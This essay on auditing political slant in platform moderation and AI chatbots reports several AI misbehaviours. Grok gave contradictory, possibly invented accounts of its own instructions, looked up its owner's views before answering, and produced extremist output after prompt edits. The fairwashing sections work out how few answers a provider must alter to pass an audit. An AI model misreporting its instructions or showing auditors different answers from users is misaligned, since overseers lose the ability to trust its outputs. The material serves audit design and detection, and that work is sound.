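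This study concerned ranking, not moderation, so it doesn't prove that Twitter did not censor conservatives, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A platform can promote one side's posts and also wrongly remove more of them than of the other side's. The experiment also couldn't explain why ranking helped the right. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues found the same pattern in feeds collected after Musk bought Twitter but before he renamed it. They favour the explanation that right-leaning accounts may post more agitating content, or get more attention from Musk, over the explanation that the algorithm responds to their politics.

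The ranked feed may also change opinions. Bocconi University describes a 2023 experiment on nearly 5,000 American users of X, which researchers ran independently of the company. They randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed and found that the ranked feed shifted political attitudes towards conservative positions. Ranking is therefore worth auditing separately, with different methods from those used for removals and labels.

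### Internal data on Israel and Palestine

Fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Many users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, including with automated tools. Meta hired BSR, a consultancy and network of more than 300 companies, which published its results in September 2022.

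BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected on all sides. It also reviewed individual content removals and account restrictions, as well as internal data on moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. No outside group had comparable access, but Meta's data did not meet the standard needed for detailed publication, so the report contains almost no numbers. BSR also wrote that nobody should consider its work an audit.

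The investigation found that Meta wrongly removed Palestinian posts and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts. Meta also left up incitement against Israelis, Palestinians and Jews abroad. It wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. It seemed to miss more violations in Hebrew, but it had no measure of missed violations.

Comparing wrongful removals per user allows for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but it doesn't give a false positive rate because it ignores how many acceptable posts each group writes. Suppose each language has a million users, Arabic speakers write ten acceptable posts each and Hebrew speakers five, and Meta wrongly removes 1% of acceptable posts in both languages. It will remove 100,000 in Arabic and 50,000 in Hebrew, twice as many per user, without any slant. BSR acknowledged a similar gap in its evidence, because Meta had no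 data on how common violations were in Israel and Palestine.

BSR's evidence about how the system worked is stronger. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, so software would check for a threat in Arabic but not for the same threat in Hebrew. An auditor can see without counting any posts that this fails the same-verdict standard.

Moderators may also have judged posts in Palestinian Arabic without understanding the dialect. Their decisions then became training data for the Arabic classifier, which probably learned their mistakes. BSR presented these as likely causes for Meta to investigate, not as measured effects.

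In another failure, a worker at an outsourcing firm added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Instagram users then couldn't use the tag to find posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Meta's written policy would have affected Palestinians more than Israelis even with perfect enforcement. It banned praise for organisations on the company's list of dangerous groups, which drew on American terrorist designations that disproportionately name Muslim groups. The list included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the policy had no exception for praising something Hamas did as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule when discussing local politics, and the penalties were severe.

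BSR concluded that Meta had shown several kinds of unintentional bias but no intentional bias. The conclusion about intent is less certain, because BSR relied partly on interviews and materials that Meta provided. Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups welcomed the report in a joint statement but continued to call Meta's suppression of Palestinian voices deliberate.

### What Meta did with the findings

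Sissons (2022) set out Meta's first response to BSR's 21 recommendations in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*. Meta promised to carry out ten, partly carry out four and assess six, and it rejected one. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented and one as in progress, and planned no further action on four.

The count of 16 is generous because it includes four recommendations that Meta says it had met before BSR's review. It also includes one that Meta had agreed to only in part, which was to add staff and resources to its channels for urgent complaints. The most relevant change for Arabic speakers came in November 2024, when Meta began sending posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change.

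Meta also abandoned a plan to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, citing limited resources. Auditors would need such figures to compare how well Meta detects antisemitic, Islamophobic and anti-Arab posts. Meta changed its procedures without conceding that the old ones were biased. According to a footnote in its response, publishing the response does not mean that Meta accepts any of BSR's findings.

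### Cases that Human Rights Watch collected

After the Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, Human Rights Watch asked social media users for evidence of censorship. It posted the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited examples from any viewpoint. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 reports and excluded those that had too little evidence or might incite violence or discrimination. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

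This ratio does not show how often Meta suppressed each side. As with data donation, respondents were self-selected, and Human Rights Watch sent the request through its own accounts. Pro-Palestinian posts may also have been much more common. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the cases need not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, but still called the censorship "systemic and global". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that about 1,000 examples, out of the enormous number of posts about the war, could not prove systemic censorship.

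Meta is right about the proportion, but the cases still show a lot. Each had screenshots or other evidence, and Human Rights Watch found six kinds of restriction that each recurred at least 100 times. In over 300 cases, users could not appeal. This suggests a fault in the appeals system, which matters even if Meta treated both sides equally badly.

The cases also suggest that better handling of Arabic would not be enough. They came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, so poor knowledge of dialects can't explain most of them. Human Rights Watch blamed the policy on dangerous organisations, inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts, government requests and heavy use of automation. BSR had reached a similar view of the policy from internal material. Because the two organisations used such different methods, their agreement about the policy justifies more confidence than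 either the number of cases or BSR's unpublished data would alone.

The Oversight Board reported in December 2023 that Meta had lowered the thresholds of some classifiers after the attack to catch more violent content. The Board found that this made wrongful removals more likely. Human Rights Watch could document such removals but could not see the thresholds behind them.

### The Twitter Files

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk gave a small group of journalists, including Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss, access to internal messages and records. In December they began publishing extracts as the "Twitter Files". The first instalment described how staff blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop shortly before the 2020 election. Another showed that staff had limited the reach of several conservative accounts and kept Jay Bhattacharya, a critic of COVID lockdowns,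 out of the site's trending topics.

The documents are good evidence that these decisions happened and of how staff justified them. Nobody seriously disputes that Twitter made the decision on the laptop story, which its former chief executive Jack Dorsey had already called a mistake. The users whose reach Twitter limited could not have proved it from outside the company.

The Twitter Files do not establish that Twitter treated conservatives worse than comparable liberals. The journalists published selected examples, not a full list of restricted accounts, and Taibbi reported that Twitter had granted requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign. An auditor would need the full list, the reason for each restriction and a sample of similar accounts that Twitter did not restrict. Mosleh and colleagues' study of suspensions had rates for both sides but not Twitter's reasons,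 so the study and the files would have been more useful together.

Readers also disagree about whether the government coerced Twitter. In 2023, after Musk had bought the company, its lawyers argued in court that the files did not show coercion.

### Hashtag counts on TikTok and Instagram

In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, compared how many posts carried the same hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. On ordinary political and entertainment subjects, Instagram had roughly twice as many. On subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Hong Kong protests, the ratio was many times higher. The researchers saw a strong possibility that TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, was promoting or suppressing posts to suit the Chinese government.

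Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Instagram is much older, so its totals include years in which TikTok barely existed. Suppose a protest in 2014 led to 300,000 Instagram posts, and each platform later gained 10,000 posts a year on the subject for six years. Instagram would then have 360,000 posts and TikTok 60,000, a sixth as many, even if TikTok suppressed nothing. The two platforms also have different users. TikTok left Hong Kong in 2020 and India banned it that year, so many people with the most reason to post about Hong Kong or Kashmir could not use it.

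These objections keep the ratios from proving suppression, but they don't rule it out. A better comparison would count only posts from the same months and countries, and check whether TikTok's search finds posts that researchers know exist. In January 2024 TikTok removed the search function from the tool that had supplied its hashtag counts, which made even the flawed comparison hard to repeat.

### Government inquiries and TikTok's new owners

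In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked the public for examples of technology companies restricting people because of their speech or affiliations. As with Human Rights Watch's request, the responses can reveal real mistakes but can't show whether companies treated two sides differently.

A research review published by Tech Policy Press found little empirical evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives. This finding is weaker than evidence of equal treatment because, according to the review, platforms have cut back the data researchers need to check for bias.

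Congressional committees can demand internal documents, and this power has led companies to make some admissions. In a 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID, and that the pressure was wrong. Google made a similar statement about YouTube in 2025 and offered some banned creators a way to return to the platform. Both companies said their moderation decisions were their own. The letters are evidence of government pressure, but neither compares error rates for left-wing and right-wing posts.

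The courts have not settled the matter either. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the people and states suing over such pressure lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the government had acted unlawfully. The European Commission's 2025 fine on X did not concern slanted moderation.

The complaints changed direction in January 2026, when a joint venture with American investors, including Oracle, took over TikTok's US business. Within days, users reported that videos critical of President Trump or of immigration raids were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether the company was censoring criticism of Trump.

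A power failure should affect cooking videos as much as political ones, and views for both should recover when the service does, whereas suppression should mainly affect critical videos. Screenshots of individual videos with no views fit either explanation, so a test would need view counts for political and non-political videos posted in the same hours, preferably with TikTok's own records of the failure.

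### Which findings companies accepted

The companies' reactions varied with the investigators' access, but also with the kind of claim they made.

| Investigation | Main access | Company's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kyl's review | Interviews with conservatives | Changed an advertising rule and added staff |
| Civil rights audit | Interviews, company staff and trial results | Revised guidance for moderators but kept the exemptions for politicians |
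| Twitter's ranking study | A randomised experiment inside the company | Published the result without knowing the cause |
| BSR's review | Internal data, staff and individual cases | Adopted many recommendations but accepted no finding |
| Human Rights Watch's collection | Cases that users submitted | Rejected the claim of systemic censorship |
| Hashtag comparison | Public counts | Removed the search function that supplied the counts |

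Companies most readily acted on specific faults that their own staff could confirm, such as a missing Hebrew classifier or a ban on pictures of medical tubes. These faults have obvious remedies, and a company can fix them without admitting that it treated one group worse. Internal access helped BSR find several of these faults, but Kyl's team found one through interviews alone.

The longest disputes were about how often moderation harms each side. Human Rights Watch collected cases but had no total, the Twitter Files showed decisions but had no comparison group, and the hashtag counts used totals that covered different years and users. In each dispute, the company held records that could have narrowed the disagreement, but it had little reason to release them if they might prove its critics right. Auditors could examine such records for slant in the yearly audits under the Digital Services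 Act, but they aren't required to.

Internal access did not guarantee an answer either. Facebook stopped its researchers' work on Instagram, and BSR couldn't publish the data behind its conclusions. Outsiders could check more of the dialect research because the collections of tweets were public, but the studies could not show what a platform did with the scores. None of these investigations combined a random sample of a platform's posts, independent judgements of those posts and published error rates for both sides.

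## Detecting a deliberate change to a deployed system

The investigations described so far mostly looked for slant that had lasted for months or years. But an operator can change a chatbot's verdicts overnight by editing its system prompt, and can reverse the edit before anyone has designed an audit. To detect such a change, auditors need a record of the system's earlier answers, so they have to start collecting answers before anything seems wrong.

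### Signs of steering, and why they are not proof

Bias absorbed in training comes from a lot of text, so it usually affects many related questions and changes only when the company updates the model. Deliberate steering tends to begin suddenly and affect a narrow topic, often one involving named people. It may also be absent from other versions of the same model, such as the one developers use without the product's system prompt.

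All of these signs can have an innocent cause. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a line in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude stating that Donald Trump was president, which was included because the model's training data ended in October 2024. Such an edit corrects a mistake, but it is also deliberate, takes effect at once, concerns one fact about one politician, and doesn't reach developers who use the model without that prompt.

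Answers can also shift when nobody has tried to steer them. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Over the campaign, words such as "charismatic" and "compassionate" shifted mostly towards Kamala Harris in the models' answers, while "competent" and "trustworthy" shifted towards Donald Trump. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the researchers don't attribute these shifts to Harris's nomination alone, since many other factors could have caused them.

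A company can also steer a system without producing any of these signs. If it steers the model through training, it can do so gradually and across a wide range of topics, and the slant will then appear in every version it sells. To establish that somebody steered a system, an auditor needs the text of the instruction, an admission from the company, or a test that isolates the change.

### Grok's prompt in February, May and July 2025

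In February 2025, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because Grok's developer, xAI, let users read the prompt. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of who was responsible.

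On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a baseball player's salary. CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause, because editing it is the quickest way to change a bot's output.

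More than a day later, xAI confirmed that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not name the person. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Grok's own replies were useless as evidence. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claims, but told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that somebody had, and gave her what it presented as the instruction. Platformer warns that chatbots can invent such text. Within a few hours the claims stopped and many of the replies were deleted, so anyone who began collecting evidence the next day would have found little.

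In early July, xAI edited the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon noticed Grok's answers moving to the right, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, traced the shift to the new prompt, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

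Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an outdated instruction in the prompt, not the underlying model. The instruction had led the bot to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

In the same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel", as Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*. For another user, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison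 of both sides.

The prompt that Willison obtained did not tell Grok to consult Musk, although the model's searches for its owner's opinions seem like strong evidence of steering. Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended, and that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should look for his views. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Neither the prompt nor the searches can rule out that training encouraged the behaviour.

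### The New York Times replay test

The New York Times could rerun old versions of Grok's prompts because xAI had published them with dates. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, using prompts from different dates. The newspaper analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results.

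One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the newspaper passage that FlowingData quotes.

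Those shares correspond to answers moving right on roughly 22 questions and left on 14. If each of these answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an overall move to the right. The individual answers are better evidence, because several changed in ways that match the new instructions. The newspaper also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. That version's answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

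A replay is more informative than a comparison of saved answers from May and July, because the auditor can keep the questions and the model the same and change only the prompt. But it uses whichever model the API offers on the day of the test, so it may not reproduce what people saw on X in May. It also measures only the effects of the edits. xAI's motive is easier to judge from the wording and timing of the prompts, since some edits followed Musk's own complaints.

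### Later episodes and steering by users

In November 2025, Grok began generating extravagant praise for Musk, including that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" (wording questions to trick a system) and that many of the posts disappeared. The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended. This makes Musk's explanation less convincing, but it doesn't show that anyone had edited Grok's instructions.

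Users clearly caused a different episode in August 2026. They used a loophole involving X profile descriptions to make Grok post offensive messages about Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). Someone who saved only Grok's replies, without the profiles and questions behind them, could have blamed the company.

### What published prompts leave out

A published prompt does not show changes in training or the full set of rules that decide which web pages a chatbot reads. A test of voting advice in October 2026 shows how much these can matter. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American races. It used the models' APIs with web search on and asked each model three times per race.

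*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose a major-party candidate in 1,038 of its 1,437 answers, and 952 of those candidates (92%) were Republicans. GPT did so in 1,111 answers, and 1,082 of the candidates (97%) were Democrats. Both models also refused hundreds of times. The question required a choice, and the consumer apps declined to answer it, so these figures don't describe ordinary use or fact-checking.

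Parikh then turned off search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean was in its weights, the numbers set during training, while Grok's came from what it searched for and found. That is plausible, but Parikh also supplied the names, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of search.

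The Grok test also revealed a problem with repeating the newspaper's method. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that every request carried about 1,240 tokens, or word fragments, that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh suspects hidden instructions, though nobody outside the company has shown what the extra text contained. An auditor who replays an old prompt through such an API also tests whatever the company has added to it.

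Companies can also leave edits out of the public record. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, did not find it in the published history and noted that xAI updated the files by hand. An auditor who reran the published prompts would have missed one of the instructions that xAI blamed for the posts.

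The public files are also templates, which the company's software can fill in when somebody asks a question. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the files cover the main chat assistant, search summaries and a feature called "Grok Explain". An auditor can check whether the files are complete by comparing the live bot's answers with those from a replay that uses the files, just as an auditor can compare an app with its API.

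### Setting up a monitor

An auditor can watch for changes in any chatbot, whether or not its prompts are published, by repeatedly asking it to judge the same claims. The claims should concern settled past events, so that the correct verdicts don't change with the news. They should cover both political sides and people the operator might want to protect or attack, such as its owner. Some should have nothing to do with politics, because the South African claims of May 2025 appeared in answers about baseball and television.

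The auditor should use the same wording and settings in every run and start a new conversation for each claim. The auditor might run the full panel weekly and a few questions every hour, because a weekly run would probably have missed the May episode. For each run, the auditor should save the full replies, the pages cited, the time, any version number and the prompt published that day, and deposit a copy with an independent archive.

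The auditor uses the first two or three months as a baseline, recording the most common verdict for each claim, and then counts how many verdicts differ from it each week. If the auditor compared each week only with the one before, a lasting change would show up once and then look normal.

Take a panel of 300 claims on which 9 verdicts a week normally differ from the baseline. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of changing, the typical variation in the weekly count is

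$$\sqrt{300 \times 0.03 \times 0.97} \approx 2.95$$

The auditor sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which means 18 or more changes in a week. Chance alone would set it off about once in four years. One week there are 24 changes, a count that would occur by chance about once in 60,000 weeks.

Real counts can vary more than this, because one routine update may affect a dozen claims together. The auditor should also look at the individual baseline weeks. If any of them had 22 changes, 24 would be much less remarkable.

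About nine of the 24 changes are probably random, so the next step is to repeat all 24 claims, perhaps 20 times each. The auditor should also repeat some claims that did not change. Say that 15 claims now get the new verdict nearly every time. If they are spread across health, sport and foreign news, a general update is the likeliest cause. But if 13 of them concern one senator, who appears in only 20 of the 300 claims, and all 13 have moved from "false" to "true", the auditor has good reason to suspect steering. A few further tests can narrow down the source:

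| What the auditor finds | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Rival chatbots have changed their verdicts on the same claims | New evidence or planted pages on the web |
| The change disappears when search is off | The pages retrieved, or the rules for choosing them |
| The change is absent from the API version without the product's prompt | The system prompt or another part of the product |
| The change appears in every version of the model | A change in training |

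One overall count can miss an instruction that affects only a few claims. If only three of the 300 claims concern the chatbot's owner and all three verdicts change, the weekly total rises from about 9 to 12, well below the alarm threshold. The auditor should therefore include at least 20 claims about each important person and count the changes for each person separately. At the same 3% rate, four or more changes among 20 claims would occur by chance about once in 375 weeks. Ten groups of this size would together produce a false alarm about every nine months, so the auditor should repeat the test to confirm any alarm before publishing it.

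To detect slow steering, the auditor also needs a rule based on totals over a longer period. A rise from 9 to 12 changes a week could easily go several months without setting off the weekly alarm. But over ten weeks it would produce about 120 changes instead of 90, and those 30 extra changes are more than three times the typical variation in the ten-week total. None of these rules will help if the company recognises the auditor's account and gives it unsteered answers, a form of fairwashing.

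### Four language systems monitored in 2025

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran AI Watchman, a public monitor of what AI systems refuse to reproduce. They used 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. About every two weeks, they prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and every week they submitted the pages to OpenAI's moderation service. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia couldn't affect the results.

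Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Consistency between runs also varied greatly. GPT-4.1 refused 5.55% of the pages in some runs but not in others, compared with 1.99% for GPT-5 and 0.22% for DeepSeek in English. These figures include any real policy changes as well as random variation, but an alarm rule that suited DeepSeek would still go off very often for GPT-4.1.

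Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model. But each topic had at most ten pages, so the model refused only about four more pages than before. With hundreds of topics, a few such jumps could easily occur by chance.

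The evidence on abortion is better. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 refused two pages on the subject after refusing none before, and refusals by GPT-4.1 rose shortly afterwards. Dai and colleagues then sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Abortion" outright 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page they used as a control.

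GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 repeats, although it had not refused that page in any of the four scheduled runs. If the refusal rate had already been 75%, four runs without a refusal would occur only about once in 250 tries, so the model had probably become stricter. A hundred repeats from before September would have made this much clearer. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that week, but OpenAI announced no policy change, and the researchers say they can only speculate about the cause.

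AI Watchman's procedure changed during the study. From 15 August, when a model refused a page because of its length, the monitor sent a shorter version and counted a refusal only if the model refused that too. Length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals even with these retries, so the new procedure could have lowered the model's measured refusal rate without any change in the model. An auditor who improves a method partway through a study should run both the old and new versions for a few weeks.

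Counting refusals also misses changes that make a system substitute a different answer instead of refusing. In April 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it instead described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. AI Watchman doesn't count such substitutions as refusals, which is a good reason to save complete answers.

Running the monitor weekly for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees, and repeating every query 100 times would cost about 100 times as much. Most of the expense comes from asking models to reproduce whole articles. A panel of 300 one-sentence claims would cost far less, so the auditor could afford to repeat the queries for claims whose results change.

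### Planted sources and coordinated ratings

People outside the company can also steer a verdict system, for example by publishing pages that it retrieves. An experiment around Japan's lower house election of February 2026 shows how strongly sources can affect a chatbot's answers. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models profiles of invented voters, varied the voters' policy views, gender and region, and collected 36,300 observations. Left-leaning views led all five models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although the ballot had eleven parties. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to which sources the models could reach.

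A party whose pages chatbots can easily read may gain an advantage over one whose pages they can't, even if no one planned it. A group could also create this advantage on purpose by publishing many pages on topics that other outlets cover thinly or keep behind paywalls.

It is harder to say how often planted pages change verdicts. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots gave false claims in answer to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The rise could come from more web searching and worse sources, or from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse.

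To test for contamination, an auditor can save the pages that a chatbot cited before and after its verdict changed. The auditor then turns search off and gives the same model the claim with each set of pages. If the verdict changes with the pages, the sources explain the change. The operator could still have caused it by altering which sites the chatbot searches, so the auditor should also check whether the old pages are still online and easy to find with an ordinary search engine.

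Groups can also try to manipulate crowd systems by coordinating their ratings. When Truong and colleagues simulated Community Notes, a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted. The bridging algorithm offers some protection against a group whose members all rate like one camp, so a more effective group would need accounts that seem to belong to both camps.

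Such accounts take time to build up, and using them leaves traces in the ratings, which X publishes. An auditor can look for accounts that usually disagree but give the same unusual ratings to the same notes within minutes of each other. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many unconnected people may rate a note at once after a popular account links to it, so the auditor should look for the same accounts acting together on several notes that nobody had publicised.

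## Checking whether the auditor sees what users see

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them with a fairer system than the one its users get, a practice researchers call *fairwashing*. For example, a platform could give a regulator access to a lenient classifier while running a harsher one on the site, so even a carefully designed test would measure the wrong system.

Companies often know when an audit is under way. Regulators currently have to notify platforms in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). Researchers usually have to log in to an official interface. But a difference between what auditors and users see can also be unintentional, because research interfaces are separate software that can break or leave things out. Finding such a difference is usually easier than learning why it exists.

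### Why one source is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor who has only one interface, controlled by the platform, can't detect fairwashing that passes the fairness test. The argument has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a set of queries and calculates a measure of fairness from the answers, such as the gap between two groups' flag rates.
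2. The platform runs the queries through its real system and makes the same calculation. If the result passes, it returns the real answers.
3. If the result fails, the platform finds other answers that would pass and returns those.
4. A system that really was fair could have given exactly those answers. The auditor has nothing else to compare them with, so no calculation can tell the two systems apart.

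More queries don't help, because the platform can treat the extra ones in the same way.

The proof assumes that the platform can recognise the audit queries, knows what the auditor will measure, and can find answers that pass the audit without contradicting one another. It also assumes that the auditor doesn't independently know what the answers should be. These assumptions are realistic for a dedicated audit interface, but less so when the auditor uses a public chatbot from an ordinary account, because the company may not notice the audit.

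### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points and tests a classifier on 200 posts by Republicans and 200 by Democrats. The classifier flags 32 of the Republicans' posts (16%) and 20 of the Democrats' (10%), so it fails with a gap of 6 points. If the company removes two of the 32 flags, the gap falls to 5 points and the classifier passes.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule. The company must change at least

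$$(d - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up, where *d* is the true gap, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates and $n_{\min}$ is the number of queries about the smaller group. Unbalanced tests are even easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 posts came from Republicans, changing one answer would be enough to hide the extra point.

This rule applies to flag rates, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) describe as the easiest measure to manipulate. Comparing false positive rates has a similar problem. If half of each group's posts are acceptable, each rate depends on only 100 posts, so changing one answer moves the gap by one percentage point.

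The auditor can try to catch the changes with *canary queries*, test inputs whose true output the auditor already knows. If the answer to a canary is wrong, someone has altered it. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one altered canary as

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

Here *k* is the number of canaries, *m* is the number of altered answers among *n* queries, and *q* is the chance that the company can't tell a canary from the other queries. If the company never recognises a canary (*q* = 1), the chances for a test of 400 queries are as follows:

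| Answers altered | Gap hidden in a balanced test | 10 canaries | 50 canaries | 200 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 8 | 4 points | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 20 | 10 points | 40% | 92% | Over 99% |

Fifty canaries would therefore probably expose a company that hid a large gap, but not one that altered two answers to get just under a limit. If the company recognised half of the canaries, the chance of catching those two alterations would fall from 22% to 12%.

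The formula treats each canary as an independent draw, so it understates the chance of catching the company when canaries make up much of the test. If 200 of the 400 queries are canaries and the company alters two answers at random, the exact chance of catching it is 75%. Raising that to 95% would take about 310 canaries, and the auditor would then know most of the answers before starting.

Finding reliable canaries can also be difficult. The auditor needs to know what the live system does with a post, which is not always the correct verdict. Godinot and colleagues suggest labels from crowd workers as one source, but a system that disagrees with the crowd may have made an error without treating the auditor differently. The auditor can get better labels by submitting the same post to the public service from an ordinary account shortly beforehand and recording what happens.

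The calculation also assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same query, which chatbots don't do. If 3% of a chatbot's verdicts changed between runs, as in the Claude tests described earlier, one or two of 50 canaries would fail to match even if the chatbot treated the auditor like any other user. The auditor would then need to decide how many mismatches to allow.

### Comparing the official interface with the public service

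In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' two-source method, the auditor makes that decision by checking some of the official interface's answers against a *trusted stream*, a second source of the system's real outputs that the platform does not control. The public website or app is often the most practical choice, provided the platform doesn't recognise the auditor there too. Changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users' behaviour can help the auditor avoid being recognised.

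The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the platform is honest. Suppose *e* is the share of verdicts that normally differ between them and *a* is the share that a dishonest platform alters. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share of mismatches becomes

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If an audit checks 200 verdicts and 5% normally differ from what users see, an honest platform would produce about 10 mismatches. It would produce 16 or more only about 4% of the time, so the auditor raises the alarm at 16.

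| Share of answers altered | Expected mismatches in 200 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 11 | 8% |
| 2% | 14 | 30% |
| 10% | 28 | Over 99% |

The 0.5% row corresponds to changing two answers in 400, which would almost always go unnoticed. The comparison works much better when the platform has a large gap to hide.

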